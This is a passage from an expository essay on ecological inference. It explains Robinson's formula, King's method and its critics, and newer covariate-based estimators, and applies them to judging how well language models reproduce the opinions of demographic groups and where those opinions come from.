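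If the answers in group 1 were unrelated, 36% of people would say yes to both, but only 20% do. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the correlation is −0.16 / 0.24, or −0.667. Group 2 has the same correlation, because 16% would say yes to both if the answers were unrelated, and nobody does.

Each group is 10 points from the overall 50%, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. That is 4% of the total variance of 0.25. Both η values are therefore 0.2, which makes *k*₁ = 1 / 0.04 = 25 and *k*₂ = 0.96 / 0.04 = 24. The formula gives

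25 × (−0.6) − 24 × (−0.667) = −15 + 16 = 1

as it should. Rearranging it makes the reason easier to see:

−0.6 = 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × (−0.667)

Group membership explains 4% of the variance in each answer, and the ecological correlation describes only that part. The within-group correlation has a weight of 0.96 in the overall correlation. In many comparisons between demographic groups, membership explains even less. For example, if two equally large groups split 55–45 and 45–55 on a question, membership explains only 1% of the variance in the answers.

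Robinson also used the formula to explain why ecological correlations are usually larger than individual ones. He showed that the two can be equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation across everyone. He thought this hardly ever happened, because people in the same area tend to be more alike than people in general.

Ecological correlations are usually stronger for larger areas. Merging states into divisions makes each area more mixed, which raises the correlation within areas and so lowers the ecological correlation. But it also reduces the share of variance between areas, which raises the ecological correlation, and Robinson found that this second effect is considerably stronger. The ecological correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 for states to 0.946 for divisions. A researcher who compares a model with four regions instead of 50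 states should therefore expect stronger correlations, even if people's opinions are the same.

### The opposite error

Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot stand in for individual ones. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted by Harvard Medical School, thinks many researchers overinterpreted this to mean that only individual-level data are worth analyzing. In epidemiology, according to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014), distrust of group-level studies led to a belief that individual-level associations are intrinsically closer to the truth.

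Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Response*, went back to the 1930 census to show what that belief misses. They used a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal traits and of the surrounding area together. The personal traits were race and birthplace, and the area trait was whether the state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools. The racial and immigrant make-up of the states couldn't account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. Allowing for differences between states also considerably weakened the association between a person's race or birthplace and illiteracy. Segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially for Black people.

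Robinson's own tables contain signs of this. He printed the figures for four divisions, none of them in the South: New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast. Subtracting them from the national totals gives the rest of the country, which includes the entire South:

| | Black people illiterate | White people illiterate |
|---|---|---|
| The four printed divisions | 4.1% | 2.7% |
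| The other five divisions | 19.2% | 2.9% |

In the Middle Atlantic states the two rates were almost equal, at 3.7% and 3.5%. So the correlation of 0.203 is correct for the whole country but describes neither part of it. Someone who read it as a fact about Black people, wherever they lived, would miss the effect of schools. Subramanian and colleagues call this mistake the individualistic fallacy. They don't dispute Robinson's arithmetic, which Subramanian described to Harvard Medical School as "flawless". The 1968 vote for George Wallace showed the same kind of effect, since white voters supported him more in places where more Black people lived.

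This matters for model comparisons because researchers often pool people from very different places. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the "liberal" group is everyone in the World Values Survey who placed themselves at 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-point left-right scale, regardless of country. A model's answers could match those of left-wing Germans but differ greatly from those of left-wing Egyptians, and the pooled comparison would hide the difference. Individual records don't prevent this mistake unless the researcher also keeps track of where each person lives.

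### A test of correlations that uses only group averages

Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce both the percentages for each question and the links between opinions. Their ten groups were men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. They compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, which has a version for each group trained on that group's Reddit forums. Both methods used Phi-3-mini, a small language model. The researchers drew 500 answers to every question for each group.

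OpinionGPT's average distance from the human percentages was 0.198, compared with 0.219 for persona prompting, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

The test of correlations had several steps. For each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, the researchers calculated every group's average answer. They then took two questions at a time and correlated the ten averages on one with the ten averages on the other. This produced 15,225 correlations for the survey and as many for each version of the model. They compared the two sets by correlating them, which tests whether the same pairs of questions go together, and by the root-mean-square error, which measures how far apart the correlations typically are:

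| | Match with the human pattern | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two random halves of the human respondents | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompting matched the pattern slightly better and OpinionGPT had the smaller typical error, but both did poorly. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting reached 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to −0.018.

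The paper illustrates the test by saying that respondents who care a lot about family may also care a lot about respect for authority. But the calculation compares group averages, without checking whether the same respondent holds both views, so these are ecological correlations. In the example with two groups of 100, a model could give each group its correct percentages, 60% and 40%, and answer the two questions independently. Its ecological correlation would be +1, the same as the human one, so it would pass this kind of test perfectly. Yet its correlation across persons would be 0.04, while the human one is −0.6.

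Like Robinson's, the human correlations in this study are very strong. The table doesn't give their size, but we can estimate it from the row for shuffled averages. Shuffling ten values at random produces correlations that average zero, with an average square of 1/9, or 0.11. The squared error in that row is 0.849², or 0.72. The remaining 0.61 must be the average square of the human correlations, which puts their typical size at about 0.78. Few pairs of survey questions correlate nearly that strongly across individual people. A model with a correlation of zero for every pair would also have had a typical error of 0.78, so errors of 0.638 and 0.679 are only modest improvements on that baseline.

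The ceiling of 0.999 shows that the averages hardly change when different respondents represent the same ten groups. It doesn't show that the correlations would be similar with ten other groups, and with so few points, one unusual group can change a correlation a lot. The geographic groups probably affect it most, since Germany and the Middle East are likely to differ more than men and women do. The groups also overlap, so a left-wing German woman of 60 belongs to four of them. Robinson's formula assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group, so we can't use it to work back from these figures to individuals.

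Since the averages come from each group's percentages, a model that matched all the percentages exactly would also match these correlations. The version with better percentages nevertheless had the worse pattern of correlations, because correlations depend only on the differences between groups. Suppose that support for a policy is 50%, 54% and 58% in three groups. One model gives 60%, 64% and 68%, and another gives 56%, 54% and 52%. The first is 10 points off in every group but preserves the differences exactly. The second is only 4 points off on average, but it reverses the order of the groups, which would also reverse the sign of the policy's correlation with any question the model got right.

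Williams and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism. OpinionGPT has separate weights for each group, so its versions may differ in ways unrelated to real differences between the groups, while persona prompting uses one model for all of them. The test is therefore useful for finding out whether a model gets the differences between groups right. For the links between one person's opinions, the authors suggest having the model fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

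### From resemblance to origin

Arguments about where a model got its views often rely on comparisons between groups too. A researcher compares the model's answers with those of many groups, looks for what the closest-matching groups have in common, and infers that people like them wrote the training text or rated the model's replies.

OpinionQA's income groups show how strong such a pattern can look. For the base model j1-grande, the alignment score fell at every step up the five income bands, from 0.825 to 0.794. For the tuned model text-davinci-003, it rose at every step, from 0.692 to 0.708. Numbering the bands from 1 to 5 gives correlations between income and closeness of −0.98 and +0.99. These correlations are almost perfect even though the scores differ by only 0.031 and 0.016 between the lowest and highest bands. Each band averages many people's answers, which removes almost all variation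 other than the trend. The correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, not how much they change, and it doesn't show how well income predicts whether a particular person agrees with the model.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that base models resemble similar groups because they all learned from the internet and so mimic similar pools of writers. There is now a simpler explanation, which is that the best-matched groups were those with the most evenly spread answers. For OpenAI's tuned models, they pointed to a match with the company's paid raters as a possible source of the models' views, but qualified this in a footnote. Williams and colleagues mention the match in their review of earlier work but omit the caveat.

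The match is also looser than it first appears. The raters OpenAI described were mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or white. The graduates in OpinionQA are American, and a Southeast Asian graduate who rates replies for a living may have quite different opinions. The tuned models were relatively far from Buddhists and Muslims, although Buddhism and Islam are the main religions in much of Southeast Asia. But small religious groups also tend to score lower because of sampling error, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea. AI21 Labs also tuned a model, j1-grande-v2-beta, on human feedback, but it resembled much the same groups as the base models. Human feedback doesn't seem to push every model towards educated liberals, so the cause must be something more specific to OpenAI's raters, instructions or data.

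Comparisons between countries invite the same kind of inference. Earlier studies that Williams and colleagues review found models closer to Western values, and a natural next step is to correlate a model's closeness to each country with some trait of the country, such as how many people are online. Here is an invented case in which the result would be exactly backwards:

| Country | Online | Yes among people online | Yes among people offline | Yes overall | Distance from a model at 60% |
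|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 10 points |
| B | 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| C | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Suppose the model learned only from people who are online, and it matches them perfectly in all three countries. It is still closest to the country with the fewest people online, and the correlation between a country's internet use and the model's closeness to it is −1. A researcher with only the national percentages would conclude that the model represents people who are offline. In other invented cases, the correlation could be +1 even if the model learned nothing from internet users.

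Countries with more people online also tend to be richer and more educated, and to have more English speakers, so if a model's similarity to countries correlates strongly with one of these traits, it will usually correlate strongly with the others. Statistical controls help little with a few dozen countries and such closely related traits. Even perfect controls would only show which countries a model resembles.

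### What evidence about training would add

To show that a group shaped a model's answers, a researcher has to learn something about how the developer made the model. Records of who wrote the training text and who rated the replies can show that a group had the opportunity to influence the model, but not how much influence it had. A group could write a tenth of the text and hardly affect the model's answers about abortion if its members wrote mostly about cooking.

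Comparing a base model with its own tuned version comes closer, since the two share their training text. If the base model answers yes 50% of the time and the tuned version 70%, something in the tuning caused the change. It may have been the raters' opinions, but the company also writes the raters' instructions, chooses the example conversations and decides which replies to reward, and any of these could have moved the answer.

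In the OpinionGPT study, training on a group's forum brought the model closer to that group in all ten cases, which is evidence that such text can change a model's answers. But instructing the same model to answer as a group member, with no new training, also brought it closer to nine of the ten groups. So if a researcher knows only that a model resembles a group, extra text from that group is just one possible reason.

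Even the ten improvements from training may not be due to the groups' opinions. OpinionGPT's answers varied more than the original model's for every group, and more variety can bring a model closer to almost any human population. Scoring each version against all the groups is one way to check. If training on a women's forum moves the model 5 points closer to both women and men, the text has probably made it more like Reddit users, or like people in general. If it moves 5 points closer to women but only 1 point closer to men, the 4-point difference is evidence of something specific to women.

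The most direct test is to train the model again without the group's text. The researcher needs a control, because removing any large amount of text can change the answers. Suppose the original model answers yes 62% of the time, a version trained without the group's text 55%, and a version trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen text 61%. The group's text then accounts for about 6 points, the difference between the two retrained versions. Several training runs of each kind would show whether a difference of that size could be chance, since two runs on the same data can give different answers.

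A company can test the effect of raters' backgrounds in a similar way, and more cheaply. It can have two groups with different backgrounds rate the same replies under the same instructions, tune two copies of one base model on their ratings, and compare how the copies answer survey questions. If the copies answer alike, the raters' backgrounds made little difference to those answers, even if the finished model's answers closely resemble those of one group.

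## King's method and what group totals cannot identify

Researchers sometimes want to compare a model with a group that no survey covers. They may know how many of the group's members live in each county and how each county voted, but not how the group itself voted. They then have to estimate the group's percentages from the county totals before comparing the model with the group. In 1953, three years after Robinson's paper, researchers in the University of Chicago's sociology department proposed two better ways of using such totals than correlating them. Duncan and Davis worked out the range of group percentages that the totals allow. Leo Goodman used regression to get a single estimate, which required an assumption.

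King, Rosen and Tanner (2004) report in *Information in Ecological Inference* that the colleagues who wrote the two papers were friends but didn't discuss the work before finishing it, and that supporters of the two approaches then argued for decades. The political scientist Gary King combined the approaches in his 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, which started another dispute.

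### What one area's totals prove

Suppose that a share *X* of an area's voters belong to a group and a share *T* of all its voters support a candidate. Write *b* for the candidate's support within the group and *w* for support among everyone else. In general form, the accounting identity from the Wallace example is

*T* = *X* × *b* + (1 − *X*) × *w*

The same equation, with a model's answers in place of *T*, is the starting point for estimating which groups those answers are a mixture of.

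Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009) give the example of a precinct with 100 Hispanic registered voters and 400 others. Their paper, *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem*, is a reprint of their 1998 review of King's book. In the example, a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. All 90 could have come from Hispanic voters, or none of them, so the candidate's support was between 0 and 90% among Hispanic voters and between 0 and 22.5% (90 out of 400) among the others. The two figures depend on each other. If 60 Hispanic voters (60%) supported the candidate, then 30 of the others (7.5%) did.

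The lower limit for a group rises above zero only when the candidate has more votes than there are voters outside the group. With 430 votes in this precinct, at least 30 would have to be Hispanic. The general formulas are

max(0, (*T* − (1 − *X*)) / *X*) ≤ *b* ≤ min(1, *T* / *X*)

max(0, (*T* − *X*) / (1 − *X*)) ≤ *w* ≤ min(1, *T* / (1 − *X*))

These are the Duncan-Davis bounds, which are the Fréchet bounds on the number of people who both belong to the group and support the candidate, divided by the size of the group. They hold whenever the totals are correct, so King and colleagues describe them as a 100% confidence interval.

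The bounds on *b* can't be further apart than (1 − *X*) / *X*, so they are narrow where the group makes up nearly everyone in the area. In one precinct from King's book, 88% of voting-age residents were Black and 19% of all voting-age residents voted. Black turnout there must have been between about 7% and 21%, but white turnout could have been anything from zero to 100%.

### Two areas and two explanations

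Here is an invented example with two areas of equal size:

| | Group members | Everyone else | Votes for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 (*X* = 0.2, *T* = 0.3) | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| Area 2 (*X* = 0.6, *T* = 0.5) | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The group cast between 0 and 20 of the candidate's votes in area 1 and between 10 and 50 in area 2. Altogether, 10 to 70 of its 80 members (12.5% to 87.5%) supported the candidate. Among the other 120 people, support was between 8% and 58%. Merging the areas before calculating would have widened the bounds to 0 to 100% for the group and 0 to 67% for everyone else, so totals for small areas are worth keeping separate.

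Goodman's regression uses the difference between the areas. Group membership is 40 points higher in Area 2 and support is 20 points higher, so support rises by half a point for each point of membership. Extending that line to an area containing only group members gives 70% support, and extending it to an area with none gives 20%. With many areas, the regression finds the line that fits them best and uses it to estimate support at 100% and 0% membership.

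These estimates rely on the constancy assumption that a group's behavior does not vary systematically with the make-up of the area. *b* and *w* can still differ from place to place, as long as the differences are unrelated to *X* (and, strictly, to the number of people in the area). Kuriwaki and McCartan note that Goodman himself warned against such an assumption.

The neighborhood model instead assumes that both groups in an area behave alike, so support in each group is 30% in area 1 and 50% in area 2. The group then casts 6 votes in area 1 and 30 in area 2. That makes 36 votes from its 80 members, or 45%, while everyone else casts 44 votes, or 37%. In Freedman's precinct, Hispanic voters are a fifth of the electorate, so the model assigns them a fifth of the 90 votes, which is 18.

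| | Group, area 1 | Group, area 2 | Others, area 1 | Others, area 2 | Group overall | Others overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Neighborhood model | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 45% | 37% |

Both explanations reproduce the 30 votes and the 50 votes exactly, although one puts the groups 50 points apart and the other puts them 8 points apart. More areas wouldn't necessarily help, because both explanations would still fit if a thousand more areas all lay on the same line, *T* = 0.2 + 0.5*X*. A perfectly straight line is therefore no evidence for the constancy assumption.

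Neither assumption is safe in general. The neighborhood model usually can't be true of both small areas and the larger areas they make up. In the example, it makes the groups identical within each area, but merging the areas produces a district where they differ by 8 points. Goodman's regression can give impossible results. When Kuriwaki and McCartan applied it to part of a Wisconsin congressional district in the 2020 election, it implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had also voted for the Republican House candidate. An impossible figure can mean that the constancy assumption is false, but it can also occur by chance when the assumption is true. This is especially so for a small minority, because estimating its rate means extending the regression line far beyond the group's share of any real area.

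### How King's method works

King's method begins by rearranging the accounting identity to give *w* for every possible *b*:

*w* = *T* / (1 − *X*) − (*X* / (1 − *X*)) × *b*

On a graph with *b* along the bottom and *w* up the side, this is a downward-sloping line. King calls it a tomography line because medical scanners face a similar problem when they reconstruct the inside of a body from X-rays passed through it. The line for area 1 is *w* = 0.375 − 0.25*b*, and the line for area 2 is *w* = 1.25 − 1.5*b*. Each area's true pair of values must lie on its line, inside the square where both values are between 0 and 100%. The lines cross at *b* = 70% and *w* = 20%, which is Goodman's answer. The neighborhood model picks the point where each line crosses the diagonal *b* = *w*.

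With hundreds of areas, the lines almost never meet at one point. King assumes that the true pairs form a single cluster with a truncated bivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped hill standing on the square and cut off at the square's edges. Five numbers describe the hill: two for its center, two for its spread along *b* and *w*, and one for the correlation between them. The software searches for the five numbers that make the observed totals most probable. An area's total is probable if its line passes over a high part of the hill.

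The program then estimates each area's own pair. It draws many pairs from that area's line, taking more where the hill is higher. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Since every draw lies on the line, no estimate can fall outside the Duncan-Davis bounds. Finally, the program averages the areas' estimates, weighting each by how many members of the group live there.

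Suppose the hill is centered on 70% and 20%, and half the people in a third area belong to the group. The center implies 45% support there, but actual support is 55%. If *b* and *w* vary equally and independently, and the edges of the square are too far away to matter, the estimate for this area will be about 80% and 30%. If *b* varies much more than *w*, it will be nearer 90% and 20%. Both pairs give exactly 55%, so the choice between them depends on the shape of the hill.

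The basic version makes three assumptions:

- the pairs form one cluster of the assumed shape
- once *X* is known, the total in one area says nothing about the total in another
- *b* and *w* are unrelated to *X*

The last is the constancy assumption again, since the hill is the same for every area, whatever its make-up. Kuriwaki and McCartan therefore argue that King's basic method needs the same condition as Goodman's regression to be right. When the condition holds, King's method often makes smaller errors than Goodman's because it uses the bounds, and it also produces an estimate for each area. When the condition fails, King's method has no general way to correct the error.

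An extended version lets the center of the hill vary with other facts about the area (covariates), such as its region or average income. Then *b* and *w* only have to be unrelated to *X* among areas with the same covariates. The analyst can also include *X* itself as a covariate, and King and colleagues say the software does this by default. Goodman's regression would have no unique answer if *X* were included this way. In King's method, the bounds and a prior (an assumption about how large the effect of *X* is likely to be) provide the information missing from the totals.

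King and colleagues also state exactly what the totals leave open. Any curve on the square from the bottom left corner, where nobody supports the candidate, to the top right corner, where everybody does, must cross every area's line. This is because total support in each area goes from zero to 100% along the curve. The totals therefore can't rule out that all the true pairs lie on that curve. The diagonal is one such curve, so no set of area totals can rule out the neighborhood model.

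### The dispute over King's method

King tested his method on data for which the true answers were known. Cho recounts in *If the Assumption Fits* that the method's range of likely values covered the truth for both groups in one chapter of King's book, but for only one group in two other chapters. King argued that the method could nevertheless withstand a failure of the constancy assumption, because informative bounds firmly limit the possible error.

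Freedman and colleagues tested King's method on data with known answers and found its estimates far from the truth. Goodman's regression gave estimates similar to King's, and the neighborhood model was the most accurate. They concluded that it was premature to announce a solution. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that they had misunderstood or misrepresented his approach and their own analyses. He also complained that they had refused to share their data and software when he and the journal's editor asked.

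In *Rejoinder to King* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009), the critics answered that these objections had little substance. They mainly argued that King's method works on some datasets and fails on others, and that his diagnostic checks do not distinguish the two. But the neighborhood model's success on their data doesn't make it a good general method. It would have done badly with Wallace's vote in 1968, because Black and white voters in the same county voted so differently.

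Despite the tone of the debate, King (2000), in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, agreed with his critics that how well the method withstands false assumptions depends on the dataset, and that the bounds sometimes add little. He added that researchers can often tell which situation they are in. This is true of the bounds, since anyone can calculate their width. But wide bounds show only that a false assumption could cause large errors, not whether the assumption is false.

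Cho gives a small example that makes the problem easy to see. In six invented precincts, Bill Clinton's support depends on both a voter's group and the precinct's political leaning:

| Precinct | Leaning | Minority voters | Majority voters | Votes for Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Democratic | 80 | 120 | 128 |
| 2 | Republican | 60 | 140 | 72 |
| 3 | Democratic | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| 4 | Republican | 70 | 130 | 74 |
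| 5 | Democratic | 140 | 60 | 134 |
| 6 | Republican | 100 | 100 | 80 |

In the Democratic precincts, Clinton has the support of 70% of minority voters and 60% of majority voters. In the Republican precincts, the figures are 50% and 30%. Minority voters make up more of the Democratic precincts, which breaks the constancy assumption. Cho reports the true percentages and the estimates from Goodman's regression and King's basic method. The bounds and the neighborhood model's estimates follow from the same totals:

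| | Minority support | Majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62% | 43% |
| Duncan-Davis bounds | 20–95% | 14–78% |
| Goodman's regression | 90% | 20% |
| King's basic method | 77% | 30% |
| Neighborhood model | 54% | 49% |

King's method is more accurate than Goodman's regression, but it still estimates the gap between the groups at 47 points when the true gap is 19. The bounds can't be used to detect the error, because all the estimates fall well within them.

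Cho also ran simulations to see which of King's assumptions matters most. Both King's method and ordinary regression did well when only the shape of the cluster was wrong, or when only the second assumption failed because neighboring areas resembled one another. King later repeated the second test with a more realistic pattern of neighbors and again found almost no effect. But both methods failed when *b* and *w* were related to *X*. In 250 simulated datasets where true support was 50% in both groups, King's estimates were on average 25 standard errors from the truth for one group and about 15 for the other, compared with about 19 and 11 for regression.

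King had called this setup a worst case because its bounds carry very little information, but it does show that the method can produce wrong estimates with small standard errors. Adding more areas makes this worse because it shrinks the standard errors without reducing the bias.

The next study to be criticized was about split-ticket voting, which means voting for different parties for different offices. Burden and Kimball used King's method in 1998 and said they were the first to estimate accurately how many people did this in each congressional district. Cho and Gaines doubted this in *The Limits of Ecological Inference*. They agreed that the totals can sometimes prove that a minimum number of voters split their tickets. If 60 of 100 voters choose the Democrat for president and only 30 choose the Democrat for the House, at least half of the Democratic presidential voters must have split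 their tickets (assuming there are only two parties). A more precise estimate requires assumptions about how the districts are related.

King recommends plotting all the tomography lines and checking whether they seem to cross in one region. Cho and Gaines constructed two datasets to show how this can mislead. In one, the lines appeared to share a center although the true pairs did not follow King's distribution. In the other, the pairs followed it but were so spread out that the plot showed no center. King's standard errors also come from this distribution, so they can't be trusted if it is wrong. Cho and Gaines also pointed out that if *b* and *w* are unrelated to *X*, ordinary regression will estimate the overall averages well too, so there is little reason to prefer King's method for that purpose.

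Kuriwaki and McCartan have since tested the methods on records of anonymous ballots cast in 63 congressional districts in 2020. Among people who voted for a major-party presidential candidate, 5.2% chose the other party for the House. King's method had smaller errors than a widely used alternative based on counts of voters, but most of its estimates were still too low, typically by two or three points, which is a large error for a rate of about 5%. In the Wisconsin example, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican House candidate, but the regression estimate was 9%.

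This happened because constancy again failed to hold. Biden's and Trump's voters were each least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate. Those precincts have the most influence on where the line ends, so they bias the estimates of ticket splitting downward.

Anyone using an estimate from King's method should therefore check its bounds. In the precinct that was 88% Black, the estimate of Black turnout can't be wrong by more than about 14 points, even if every assumption is false. The program reports the estimate of white turnout there in the same format, but that estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed distribution, because the totals allow any value.

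### Narrower bounds from weaker assumptions

Between the Duncan-Davis bounds, which assume nothing, and a single estimate, which assumes a lot, there is some useful middle ground. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, replaced the constancy assumption with a weaker one. They let each group's support change with the make-up of the area, but only in a straight line:

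*b* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* and *w* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*X*, on average

Putting these into the accounting identity gives a curve for total support:

*T* = *w*₀ + (*b*₀ − *w*₀ + *w*₁)*X* + (*b*₁ − *w*₁)*X*²

Fitting the curve to the areas determines three numbers, but there are four unknowns. In the example with two areas, total support follows the straight line *T* = 0.2 + 0.5*X*. The line has no squared term, so *b*₁ and *w*₁ must be equal, but the totals don't determine their common value. A value of 0 gives Goodman's answer, and 0.5 gives the neighborhood model's.

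The common value is still limited, because support can't go below zero or above 100%. If the line holds for areas of every make-up, from those with no group members to those with only group members, the common value must be between −0.2 and 0.7. Each increase of 0.1 lowers the group's overall support by 5 points, so the group's support must be between 35% and 80%. This range is much narrower than the Duncan-Davis bounds of 12.5% to 87.5%.

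Jiang and colleagues tested the approach on real datasets with known answers, such as literacy by race in old censuses and mortality by sex. The 2018 preprint and the 2020 article give different figures. The preprint used 459 datasets and two screening rules. The first rule rejected datasets whose new bounds were inconsistent with each other or with the older Duncan-Davis bounds, and the second rejected those whose Duncan-Davis bounds were at least 70 percentage points wide. In the 181 datasets (39%) that passed both rules, the new bounds were about 45% narrower on average and failed to contain the true value in four cases. In the 289 datasets that passed the first rule, the new bounds were about 40% narrower and contained the true value 94% of the time.

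For the published article, which has the same title, Jiang, King and colleagues (2020) collected 8,430 datasets, of which 88% satisfied the screening rule. The bounds for those datasets were about 44% narrower and contained the truth about 99% of the time. The other 12% keep their Duncan-Davis bounds. The improvement for datasets that pass is nearly the same as in the preprint, but the share that passes more than doubled. If datasets that fail count as no improvement, the average reduction is roughly 18% in the preprint and 39% in the article.

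These bounds are no longer guaranteed. The preprint describes a case in which total support is one third in every area, and the areas range evenly from no group members to only group members. The method would put the group's support between 22% and 44%. But if each group's support follows a certain curve instead of a straight line, the true figure is 17%, and the totals look the same because the curves cancel out. Jiang and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is rare. In their real data, most of the misses involved the proportions of men and women, which are close to half and half nearly everywhere and so give the regression little variation to use.

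Other assumptions concern only the direction of a difference, which analysts sometimes know from history. In a study of the 1920 US elections that King and colleagues describe, the analysts treated it as nearly certain that newly enfranchised women voted less often than men, so they kept only the part of each area's line where women's turnout was lower.

In the two-area example, suppose the analyst is willing to assume that the group supports the candidate at least as much as its neighbors do. Its support is then at least 30% in area 1 and 50% in area 2, so it is at least 45% overall. Suppose also that neither group's support is lower in area 2 than in area 1. The group's overall support then can't exceed 70%. The neighborhood model and Goodman's regression become the two ends of the range:

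| What the analyst assumes | Group's support | Everyone else's support |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the totals are correct | 12.5–87.5% | 8–58% |
| Support changes with *X* in a straight line | 35–80% | 13–43% |
| The two directions above | 45–70% | 20–37% |
| Constancy (Goodman) | 70% | 20% |
| No difference within an area (neighborhood model) | 45% | 37% |

These bounds, often called monotone bounds, are only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of the directions. The true value does not always lie between the two models' estimates. For Wallace's vote in North Carolina, both models would have estimated higher support among Black voters than among other voters, when Black support was actually close to zero.

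### Controlling for differences between areas

In the most active recent work, researchers try to make the constancy assumption believable instead of avoiding it. In Cho's six precincts, the assumption is false overall but true within the three Democratic precincts and within the three Republican ones. Running Goodman's regression separately for each set gives exactly 70% and 60% in the Democratic precincts and 50% and 30% in the Republican ones. Weighting these by the number of voters gives the correct totals of 62% and 43%, so knowing whether each precinct is Democratic or Republican eliminates a 28-point error.

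McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) prove the general version in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*. They assume that, among areas with the same covariates, knowing an area's make-up and population would not change the expected values of *b* and *w*, a condition they call coarsening at random. Together with enough variation in *X*, this condition identifies each group's overall support. The values for a single area remain unidentified, because each new area adds one equation and two unknowns.

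To apply the result, a researcher fits a regression in which the effect of *X* can differ with the covariates. The researcher then uses it to predict support in each area as if everyone there belonged to the group, and averages these predictions, giving more weight to areas where more of the group lives. Because of the accounting identity, average support is a straight-line function of *X* for given covariates, so the researcher only has to work out how the covariates enter. McCartan and Kuriwaki's own estimator adds a correction based on how *X* is distributed among similar areas. In large samples, this estimator is right if either the regression or the correction is right.

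They compared methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 areas each. The data came from the kind of distribution that King's method assumes, with covariates that affected both the make-up of an area and its residents' behavior:

| Method | Covariates | Typical error | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | No | 5.4 points | 31% |
| King's method | No | 5.1 points | 22% |
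| Goodman's regression | Yes | 1.4 points | 86% |
| King's method | Yes | 1.6 points | 74% |
| McCartan and Kuriwaki | Yes | 1.3 points | 99% |

Including the covariates mattered far more than the choice of method. With them, even an ordinary regression was almost as accurate as the new estimator, although its confidence intervals were too narrow. But the simulation was designed so that the included covariates were the right ones.

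Estimation is harder with real data. Florida's voter records contain both race and party, so McCartan and Kuriwaki could check their estimates for 1,759 precincts around Miami. Without covariates, regression overestimated Republican registration by 9 points among both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative percentages for Black and Asian voters. With a large set of covariates, the errors fell to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters.

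One reason is that Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic voters were registered Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. A researcher who knows Miami would know to include Cuban origin as a covariate, but someone studying an unfamiliar place might miss a covariate like this.

In North Carolina, where Kuriwaki and McCartan made a similar check, covariates helped less. About 74% of Black voters and 20% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points, but King's method put it at 72. Adding covariates such as education, income, age and distance to a city removed about 6 points of the error. Every method overestimated the Democratic share of Black voters, by 10 to 20 points, mainly because Black voters in mostly Black neighborhoods are more Democratic than those elsewhere.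 A language model that gave the correct 74% for Black voters would seem 12 points off if a researcher compared it with the estimate from King's method.

Controlling for covariates can also remove too much of the variation the method relies on. It needs areas that have similar covariates but differ in their make-up, a requirement that McCartan and Kuriwaki call positivity. For the 1968 election, one might control for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. That would make it more plausible that white voters in similar counties supported Wallace equally, whatever the current Black share of the population. But the 1860 figure predicts the current share so well that little variation remains, and the estimates would be very unstable. The problem is worse for ticket splitting, because the precinct's make-up itself changes how people vote.

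Researchers usually can't check whether coarsening at random holds, so McCartan and Kuriwaki provide a way to assess how badly it would have to fail to change a conclusion. The largest possible bias depends on how much of the remaining variation in *T* a missing covariate explains and how closely that covariate is related to *X*. Researchers can judge whether a covariate that strong is plausible by comparing it with the ones they have.

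For party registration in North Carolina, leaving out any one of the known covariates would change the estimated racial gap by less than 10 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan therefore remain confident that a large gap exists, even though they know their estimate is about 10 points too high. For Wallace's vote, their estimate of the racial difference had the wrong sign even with covariates, and leaving out state alone could have introduced a bias of nearly 100 points.

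## Estimating which groups a model's answers are a mixture of

In an election, the analyst knows how many voters belong to each group and wants to know how they voted. Someone who claims that a model's answers are 60% liberal and 40% conservative has the opposite problem. Surveys record how liberals and conservatives answer, the researcher has the model's answers too, and the unknown is how much of each group would have to go into the blend. On a yes-or-no question, write *L*, *M* and *C* for the shares of liberals, moderates and conservatives who say yes, and *T* for the model's share. The claim is then that

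*T* = *a* × *L* + *b* × *M* + *c* × *C*

where the mixture weights *a*, *b* and *c* can't be negative and must add up to 1.

This is the accounting identity of ecological inference with the known and unknown parts swapped, which at first seems to help a lot. In an election, as McCartan and Kuriwaki point out, each new area adds unknowns. If a model's weights on the groups are the same for every question, each new question adds an equation but no unknowns, which makes the claim testable.

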